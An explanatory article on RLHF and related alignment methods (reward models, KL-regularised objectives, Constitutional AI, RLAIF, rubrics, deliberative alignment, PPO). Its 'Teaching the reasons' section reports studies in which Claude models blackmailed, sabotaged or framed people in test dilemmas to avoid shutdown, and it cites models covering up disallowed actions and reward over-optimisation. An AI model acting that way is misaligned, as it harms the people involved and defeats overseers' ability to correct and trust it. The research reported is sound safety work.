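# Reinforcement learning and preference methods for aligning language models, and what they cost

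## What alignment fine-tuning changes in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. During pretraining, it learns to predict text, mostly from the web. During post-training, developers train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset so that it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to guidelines about how to behave. Alignment fine-tuning is the part of post-training concerned with behaviour. The same algorithms are also used to improve the model's mathematics and programming, and developers tend to combine this training with alignment fine-tuning.

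### From tokens to answers

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

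π(y|x) = π(first token | x) · π(second token | x, first token) · …

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, equal to the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For example, if the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. Researchers call this distribution over answers the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning moves probability from some answers to others.

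Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, its billions of numerical parameters, to raise the probability of each next token in the training documents. This objective does not distinguish a good answer from a likely continuation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web. He also compares two models on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush, so the base model already had the fact, but only the post-trained model presented it as an answer. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, gave Bush's dates in office and stopped. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order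 and a calendar entry for 2009.

Better prediction would not teach a model to avoid common errors, because a more accurate predictor of human text would reproduce them more faithfully. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject, which is roughly what imitating human text would produce.

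### The three steps of InstructGPT

In March 2022, OpenAI published the method that most later work follows or reacts against, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from the pretrained model GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors, and called the resulting model InstructGPT.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on these with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. According to Lambert, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. SFT teaches only by imitation. Each example shows one acceptable answer, and the loss does not indicate which other answers would have been worse. Writing good demonstrations is also laborious,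 and it is often easier to judge which of two finished answers is better.

The next step used such judgements. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had generated. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one), and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

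P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is sigmoid(2.0 − 0.5), or about 82%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the contractor's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the contractor chose A and 1.70 if the contractor chose B, so a choice of B changes the scores much more. Because only the difference between scores matters, scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

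Giving each answer a single score greatly simplifies human preferences. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared ordering, so when two groups want different things, the score blends their preferences. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the team trained reward models on some of the contractors and tested them on the rest, the models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the new contractors, compared with 72.4% for the contractors in the training data. That is close to the level of human agreement, but the reward used in later training still contradicts an individual judge in about three cases out of ten. The paper acknowledges that the procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" at large.

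In the last stage, the team applied reinforcement learning, using about 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The policy generated an answer to each prompt, and the reward model scored it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, then made high-scoring answers more probable. The training also penalized drift from the SFT model. Fitting a reward model to human choices and then training against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

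Contractors preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only with SFT in about 73% of comparisons, so the preference steps improved the answers well beyond what imitation had achieved. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Measures of social bias did not significantly improve. Scores fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which the paper calls an "alignment tax". The team greatly reduced this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

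The three-step form is now mostly historical. In 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then a short round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In 2025, DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of the process. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how, in 2026, several developers train many specialist models and merge their skills into one.

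### The shared objective and its solution

Behind the last step of InstructGPT, and behind most of its successors that learn from preferences, stands one objective:

maximise (expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training (for InstructGPT, the SFT model). The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. For a given prompt, it is the sum over all answers of π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The larger the coefficient β, the more extra reward it takes to change an answer's probability by a given amount.

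Without the KL penalty, a model can learn to produce gibberish that scores highly. In an early OpenAI experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a model was trained without the penalty to continue stories with positive sentiment. It reached a mean score of about +8.0 with text such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", because the reward model was unreliable on text so unlike its training data. The penalty also preserves variety, which would be lost without it even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the policy with the highest expected reward would then put all its probability on the single best answer, or on those tied for best.

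With the term in place, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the prompt "Do people use only ten percent of their brains?" has only three possible answers. The probabilities and rewards below are invented.

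| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 2 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that is true." | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| "No." | 0.40 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.068 |
| "No, scans show activity throughout the brain." | 0.10 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.930 |

For β = 0.25, the third answer's factor is e^8, or about 2,981, and multiplying its reference probability of 0.10 by this gives 298. The other two answers come to 21.8 and 0.5. Dividing each by the total of 320.4 gives the last column. Average reward rises from 0.60 under the reference model to 0.84 with the large β and 1.93 with the small one. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.06 with the large β and 1.95 with the small one. With the large β, the false answer still appears about a third of the time, although it has the lowest reward. Training may therefore correct a model's behaviour only partly, even when the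 reward is sound and the objective is solved exactly.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer with zero prior probability stays at zero. Neural language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a small β can make a very rare answer likely. However, a method that learns by sampling has to sample that answer first.

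The formula also cannot be applied directly, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about 10^51 answers of just ten tokens. Practical methods can only approximate the target. Korbak and colleagues point out that choosing the target and approximating it are separate problems, and each can fail in its own way. To approximate the target, a method can adjust the weights until the policy comes near it, or leave the weights alone and change how answers are drawn, for instance by discarding unacceptable ones and sampling again.

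### Learned rewards and checked rewards

The reward in this objective can come from any source. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward if it verifies that the answer is correct and zero otherwise. The paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the formula above, this reward multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the optimum shifts probability from incorrect answers to correct ones but keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

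A program that checks a numerical answer or runs a set of tests gives the same output the same score every time and uses very little compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that a policy cannot raise its score from such a program through flattery, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors the policy can exploit. Programs have gaps too, and incomplete tests give full reward to wrong code that passes them. Even so, according to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, partly because checked rewards are less prone to over-optimisation and partly to let long runs explore further.

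Checking answers with a program helps only a little with guidelines about behaviour. A program can check that an answer stays under 200 words, but developers still need a reward model or another language model to judge whether an answer is tactful or a refusal was warranted.

### How far the model moves

*The Imitation Game* (2026) measured the change token by token, by checking how the base model ranked each token that the fine-tuned model chose. After SFT, the chosen token was the base model's top-ranked token at 78.9% of positions and ranked below third at 5.5%. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one prompt, changed the distribution much less. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared whole distributions on competition mathematics and found almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions for one reinforcement learning recipe, which had no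 KL penalty, and at more than 98% for another. Both papers study training for reasoning, so their figures are only suggestive for training on guidelines. Changing a small share of tokens can still change behaviour a lot, because every token affects those after it, and a refusal and a compliant answer can differ from the first word.

Researchers disagree about how deeply alignment fine-tuning changes a model. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment merely teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can transform a model's style, but rejects the larger claim. He points out that base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher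 on a range of other reasoning tests. He also cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 after a new round of post-training, with pretraining largely unchanged. The two positions are perhaps closer than they sound. Reweighting answers that a base model could already produce, if only rarely, may be enough to make an unreliable ability dependable, which seems more than a superficial change.

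### Fresh answers, fixed answers and units of cost

Training is online when it uses answers sampled from the current policy, and offline when it uses a fixed dataset. A rollout is an answer the model generates during training to be scored. InstructGPT's SFT and reward-model steps were offline, while its PPO step was online and used new rollouts. One weakness of this combination is that most of the reward model's training comparisons involved answers from the SFT models, and the policy moved away from those answers as training went on. The team repeated the cycle with new comparisons to a limited extent.

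The computing used for rollouts is commonly measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers such as 3.7 or 0.002. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, so eight chips running for a day make 192 GPU-hours. The number of FLOPs in a GPU-hour depends on the chip and on how busy the software keeps it. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs in an hour. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning and agents, grows from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

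Developers who want a model to follow guidelines can use reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, train it directly on preference pairs, or control its output at decoding time, which leaves the weights unchanged. These approaches differ in whether training needs fresh samples, how much it costs, and whether the resulting behaviour persists if someone deliberately tries to train it away. They also differ in how much use it takes before paying extra for every answer costs more than training once.

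## How written guidelines become rewards and training examples

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, and methods that learn directly from preference pairs need a label for every pair. A person or another model therefore has to turn written guidelines into scores, labels or example answers, and mistakes at this stage pass into the policy however good the training algorithm is. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, argues that the outcome of alignment depends on how developers build this data as well as on the algorithm.

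A guideline might read "give medical information but not a personal diagnosis". This wording is invented, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists medical advice among the subjects on which it may give Claude supplementary instructions. A user might describe two days of throbbing pain on one side of the head, worse in bright light, and ask what is wrong. One answer states that the user has a migraine and recommends a drug. Another describes migraine and some other causes, and lists the symptoms that would need urgent care. A third declines to discuss symptoms. The guideline plainly excludes the first answer. The third gives the user no information, but a reader who noticed only the prohibition might accept it.

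The right answer can also depend on the setting. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that it contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. If the medical guideline were a default, a hospital could switch it off in a tool for its own doctors, and the migraine answer might be fine there. Anyone labelling the answers would need to see the hospital's instructions as well as the question.

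### Human raters

InstructGPT's developers put their guidelines into written instructions for the contractors who ranked its answers. A reward model trained on such rankings learns only from the raters' choices. If raters often prefer the confident migraine answer because it is more satisfying to read, the reward model will score diagnoses higher regardless of the instructions.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a 2024 OpenAI paper, reports that when the company collected comparisons on requests about self-harm, some raters favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a mistake or changing the guideline often means paying for new labels. Raters also disagree with each other, and Song notes that on complex reasoning and coding tasks their agreement is often too low for a reward model to learn much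 from their labels.

### AI judges that read the principles

In December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's own judgements. The "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles. The team began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and collected its answers to harmful requests. For each answer, they drew a principle at random and asked the model to criticise the answer using that principle, then rewrite it. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. If the principle were the medical guideline, the model would point out that "you have a migraine" is a diagnosis and replace it with a description of possible causes.

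The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which one fitted a principle better. The team used the probabilities it gave the two options as the preference label, so an answer given a probability of 80% got a label of 0.8 rather than 1. They trained the reward model for the final round of reinforcement learning on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than earlier RLHF models of similar helpfulness, and it tended to explain its objections rather than evade the question. When trained too long, it began adding stock reassurances to its answers, an early case of a policy over-optimising its reward.

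Anthropic had kept human labels for helpfulness, but Lee and colleagues at Google replaced those too in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), using an off-the-shelf language model as the only judge. This approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). On summarising, human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to its SFT starting point 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a third test, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF. These results show that AI labels could replace ordinary crowdworkers' labels on fairly simple tasks. They are weaker evidence about guidelines that draw fine distinctions, which the judge may misread in the same way every time.

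Song lists known biases of AI judges, which tend to prefer longer answers, answers from their own model family, and whichever answer they read first. To counter these biases, developers can show each pair in both orders, correct for length, or use a judge from a different family. The preference for length matters most for the medical guideline, because a long answer that buries a diagnosis among caveats might beat a short one that follows the rule.

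### Rubrics and rules for separate features

A developer can also break the guideline into features that are easier to judge than the whole answer. In *Rule Based Rewards*, OpenAI's researchers wrote short statements such as "the answer contains an apology" and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true of an answer. They used a small set of ranked examples to fit a weight for each statement, then added the weighted sum of the probabilities to the score from a reward model for helpfulness. The method scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

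A rubric for the medical guideline might look like this, with invented features and weights:

| Feature | Weight | Diagnosis | Information | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a plausible cause | +1 | yes | yes | no |
| Lists symptoms needing urgent care | +1 | no | yes | no |
| Asserts that the user has a particular condition | −3 | yes | no | no |
| Declines to discuss the symptoms | −1 | no | no | yes |
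| Total | | −2 | +2 | −1 |

Under these weights, a refusal scores higher than a diagnosis, which the one-sentence guideline left undecided. A rubric forces its writers to make such decisions and lets others inspect them. It can still leave gaps. For example, "Your symptoms are exactly those of a migraine" asserts nothing, strictly speaking, about the user's condition, and reinforcement learning tends to find such wording if the grader accepts it.

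When OpenAI tests its models against its Model Spec, it now gives the grader both the full text of the Spec and a rubric. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The rubric accepts only one haiku. Adding a few sentences on what compliance means in each case made the grading more accurate, though in theory the Spec alone should be enough. To check the rubrics, the team wrote hypothetical answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and investigated every case where the grader disagreed with the labels.

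Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against relying heavily on the absolute scores, since the prompts are simple and everyday, and aren't weighted by importance. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so the bias towards a judge's own model family may have helped it rank first.

### Training the model to reason over the policy

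When training uses human raters, AI judges or rubrics, the model being trained need not see the guideline. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) instead taught the text of a safety policy to models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers put the relevant section of the policy into the prompt, had a model reason about how it applied, and used a judge with access to the policy to select the best results. They then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the policy and apply it unprompted. In a further round of reinforcement learning, the judge saw the policy and the final answer but not the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

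A model trained this way on the medical guideline could apply it to a request that no rater had labelled. If a user asked it to interpret a child's blood test, it might recall that the policy permits explaining what a marker measures, and do so without naming a disease. The method also needs no human-written answers. In the paper's experiments, a model whose safety training was entirely in unencoded English also resisted harmful requests in other languages and in encoded text.

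Guo and Wolfe's scores are consistent with reasoning improving compliance, though the models also differ in other ways. GPT-5 Thinking complied 89% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant, which answers without long reasoning. The gap was smaller in later versions, with 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning to see whether it has understood the policy, but this may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can reason this way, stating the policy correctly would be weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

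### Teaching the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in the training data. Nearly all the alignment data was ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with tools such as email. They think that where training gave it no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation.

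The team then compared ways of closing the gap, mostly supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the model's average rate of misbehavior across three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
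| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the first training set showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test, but training on this set helped only a little. To get answers with more reasoning, the team added an instruction to the prompt, for instance telling the model to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and removed it before training. The advice data were less similar to the test. In these examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model discussed what to do without using tools or facing any threat to itself.

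The models differed more outside the three dilemmas. In Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had already seen this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on dilemmas like the test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues regard the blackmail as a symptom of a broad weakness. In their view, training on close imitations of the test can stop the blackmail without correcting the weakness. It also makes the test less useful, because a good score is then little evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

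The quality of the explanations seems to matter more than the change of setting. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the team skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly better than with no further training. A good example answer for the medical guideline would therefore explain that the model cannot examine the user, that a confident error could delay treatment, and that information helps the user decide whether to see a doctor.

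The team also trained models on documents before any chat training. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution's content better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers, perhaps because models gain most of their knowledge from documents. In tests on a smaller model, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining*, which Anthropic published in the same month, likewise reports that a model generalises better from alignment training if it is first taught the content of its specification.

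Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some data generalise better than others, but on a limited set of tests and with models that were already old. They had no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They also found a narrow effect themselves, in that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey adds that Claude and other systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Teaching reasons looks like the better method, but it has not made models behave well reliably in new situations.

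### Cost, consistency and faithfulness

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, comparing two summaries cost about $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a human annotator. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons cost $6,000 with an AI and $67,000 with humans. The human figure is for ordinary annotators, and doctors judging medical answers would cost far more. When the guideline changes, a developer with an AI judge can relabel the whole dataset without recruiting anyone. People then work on writing the guideline and checking the judge. At OpenAI, at least one researcher reviewed each prompt and rubric in the Model Spec tests.

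An AI judge is more consistent than a group of raters, but its scores still vary, so Guo and Wolfe have the grader score each answer five times and use the median. A consistent judge can also misunderstand the guideline. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, the result was worse than with a simple check that the model had behaved well. They think that the preference model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of what good behaviour looked like in these dilemmas. Such errors are harder to notice with a single judge, because it can apply the same wrong reading 100,000 times without the disagreement between human raters that reveals an unclear guideline.

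Rubrics are probably the most faithful option when a guideline's writers can list what they want, as they nearly can for the medical guideline. Explanations or reasoning over the full text are more likely to convey what the writers meant by "be honest" or "respect the user's autonomy", where they cannot make such a list. These methods still depend on a model's interpretation, so the writers have to check the results against cases they have judged themselves.

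### What Anthropic and OpenAI use in 2026

Both companies combine several of these methods. Anthropic's new constitution, published in January 2026, replaced the earlier list of principles with long explanations but kept fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters, such as help with biological weapons. Claude uses the constitution to generate documents, conversations, model answers and rankings of answers, which can all be used to train later models. Kutasov and colleagues describe the current sequence as training on documents about the constitution, then supervised fine-tuning on good answers to difficult questions, then reinforcement learning in varied environments. During reinforcement learning, simply adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary chat prompts made misbehaviour in the dilemmas fall faster.

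OpenAI publishes less about its training. It says the Model Spec describes the behaviour it wants and deliberately leaves out the training methods, because different behaviours need different techniques and the techniques change. The Spec is written mainly for people, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for Claude. Many of the Spec's examples pair a compliant answer with a violation, as a preference pair does, but OpenAI does not say whether it trains on them. It says deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution, since a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

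## The case for reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from scores for answers it wrote itself, which supporters see as the approach's main strength. A dataset of good examples contains answers written by people or other models, so it leaves out most of the mistakes this model makes.

Suppose a model often answers questions about headaches with "You have a migraine", which breaks the guideline against personal diagnoses. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of this sentence only indirectly, by raising the probability of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the sentence, the reward model gives it a low score, and the update lowers its probability directly. If the model then starts refusing to discuss symptoms at all, the next batch of answers will contain the refusals and training can correct those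 too, so nobody has to predict the model's faults.

A reward also applies to answers that no dataset contains. A programmer can write tests for a function without knowing the best way to write it, and a model trained against those tests may find a better solution than any in its training examples. Zeng and colleagues expect the preference stage to generalise further than imitation, because it teaches a model to tell better behaviour from worse.

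*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, offers some evidence for this. The team applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, using about 144,000 questions from the same fine-tuning data. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose on two Chinese tests outside the training topics, from 84.6% to 88.8% and from 73.2% to 79.6%. Since the questions were not new, the gains must have come from the model's fresh answers and their scores, or simply from more training, which the comparison does not rule out. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the same method brought a much larger model closer to human preferences and raised its benchmark scores, especially where supervised examples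 were scarce.

### The policy gradient

A program that runs tests returns a number, and no calculus connects that number to the model's weights. Policy-gradient methods get around this with a simple rule:

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(answer | prompt)

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more probable. The advantage is how much better the answer did than expected for that prompt. The weights move along the gradient when the advantage is positive and the opposite way when it is negative. The reward only multiplies the gradient, so it can come from a person, a network or a program.

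The three answers about whether people use ten percent of their brains illustrate the rule. Their probabilities were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and their rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so the average reward was 0.60 and the advantages were −0.60, 0.40 and 1.40. If the model had one adjustable number for each answer, the average push on that number would be the answer's probability times its advantage, or −0.30, +0.16 and +0.14. The best answer at first gets a slightly weaker push than the plain "No." because the model writes it only one time in ten. The push strengthens as the answer becomes more common, but an answer the model never writes gets no direct push.

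The quantity subtracted from the reward, here 0.60, is called the baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates much less noisy. With rewards of 100, 101 and 102 and no baseline, every answer the model wrote would get a large push upwards, including the false one, and the small differences between answers would show only after many samples. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, uses a plain baseline such as the average of recent rewards. Most later algorithms differ from it in how they choose the baseline and how they limit the size of updates.

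### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). The version for language models uses four models, often of similar size.

| Model | What it computes | Does this training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answer and gives each token a probability | Yes |
| Reference model | The probability of the same tokens before this stage | No |
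| Reward model | One score for the finished answer | No |
| Value model | At each token, a prediction of the reward still to come | Yes |

Each step begins by sampling an answer from the policy. Suppose a user describes a throbbing headache and the policy writes four tokens, "It could be migraine". The reward model gives the whole answer a score of 1.5. All the numbers in this example are invented. If an answer is cut off by the length limit, Lambert recommends giving it a fixed penalty instead, because reward models score truncated text unpredictably.

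The software then subtracts a KL penalty for each token, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If β is 0.1, and the policy gave "could" a probability of 0.50 while the reference model gave it 0.25, the penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. The two models give the other three tokens the same probabilities, so the penalty for those is zero. When the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the penalty is negative, and subtracting it raises the reward slightly. But averaged over the policy's own answers, the total penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

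The next step is to calculate the advantages. Before each token, the value model predicts the reward still to come. It predicts 0.50 at the start and after "It", when the answer could still continue "It is a migraine". The prediction rises to 1.30 after "It could", which rules out an unhedged diagnosis.

| Token | Reward after penalty | Prediction before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
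|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.93 |
| could | −0.07 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| be | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| migraine | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With λ = 0, a token's advantage is its own reward plus the next prediction, minus the prediction before it. For "could" this is −0.07 + 1.30 − 0.50 = 0.73, so most of the credit goes to the word that raised the predicted reward. But if the value model's predictions are wrong, the credit goes to the wrong tokens. With λ = 1, the advantage is the actual total reward from that token on, minus the prediction before it. This relies much less on the value model, but "It" now receives credit for what followed. PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation, in which the developer sets λ between 0 and 1. The step also trains the value model, which predicted 0.50 at the start. The answer earned 1.43, so training raises that prediction.

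The last stage is the update itself. PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch of answers, so after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. The algorithm tracks this with the probability ratio, which is the token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The objective for each token is:

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

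With ε = 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. At the first gradient step, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Suppose that a few steps later the probability of "could" has risen from 0.50 to 0.675, a ratio of 1.35. Its advantage of 0.73 is positive, so the ratio counts as 1.2, and the objective is 1.2 × 0.73 = 0.88 instead of 1.35 × 0.73 = 0.99. Raising the probability further would leave the objective at 0.88, so the gradient for this token is zero.

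For a token with a negative advantage, the objective stops pushing the probability down once the ratio falls below 0.8. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping never blocks a correction. If such a token has become more probable, with a ratio of 1.35, the unclipped term is smaller and the full gradient pushes the probability back down. A ratio can still pass 1.2, because clipping only removes the token's own push in that direction, and updates for other tokens change the same weights.

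The software usually takes one to four gradient steps on a set of answers, then discards them and samples new ones. Clipping compares the policy with a version from a few steps earlier, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference model. Even if the policy always stays within the clipping range, it can move far from the reference model over thousands of steps, so PPO for language models normally uses both.

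Schulman and colleagues compared several ways of restraining policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty on each update scored 0.74. With no restraint the score was −0.39, worse than acting at random, because the policy collapsed on one task.

### Doing without the value model

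The value model is the most awkward part of PPO. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of extra memory and computation. It is also hard to train because, as *DeepSeekMath* points out, the reward model usually scores only the last token, while the value model has to make accurate predictions at every token. InstructGPT's value model was initialized from the reward model, and this became a common choice.

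Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that language models mostly do not have the instability problem that PPO solves. The networks in the 2017 robotics tests had two layers of 64 units and started from random weights, so a few unlucky samples could ruin them. A language model starts from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and at each position most of the probability is already on a few sensible tokens. When the team varied λ with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward was highest at λ = 1, the setting that relies least on the value model, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference.

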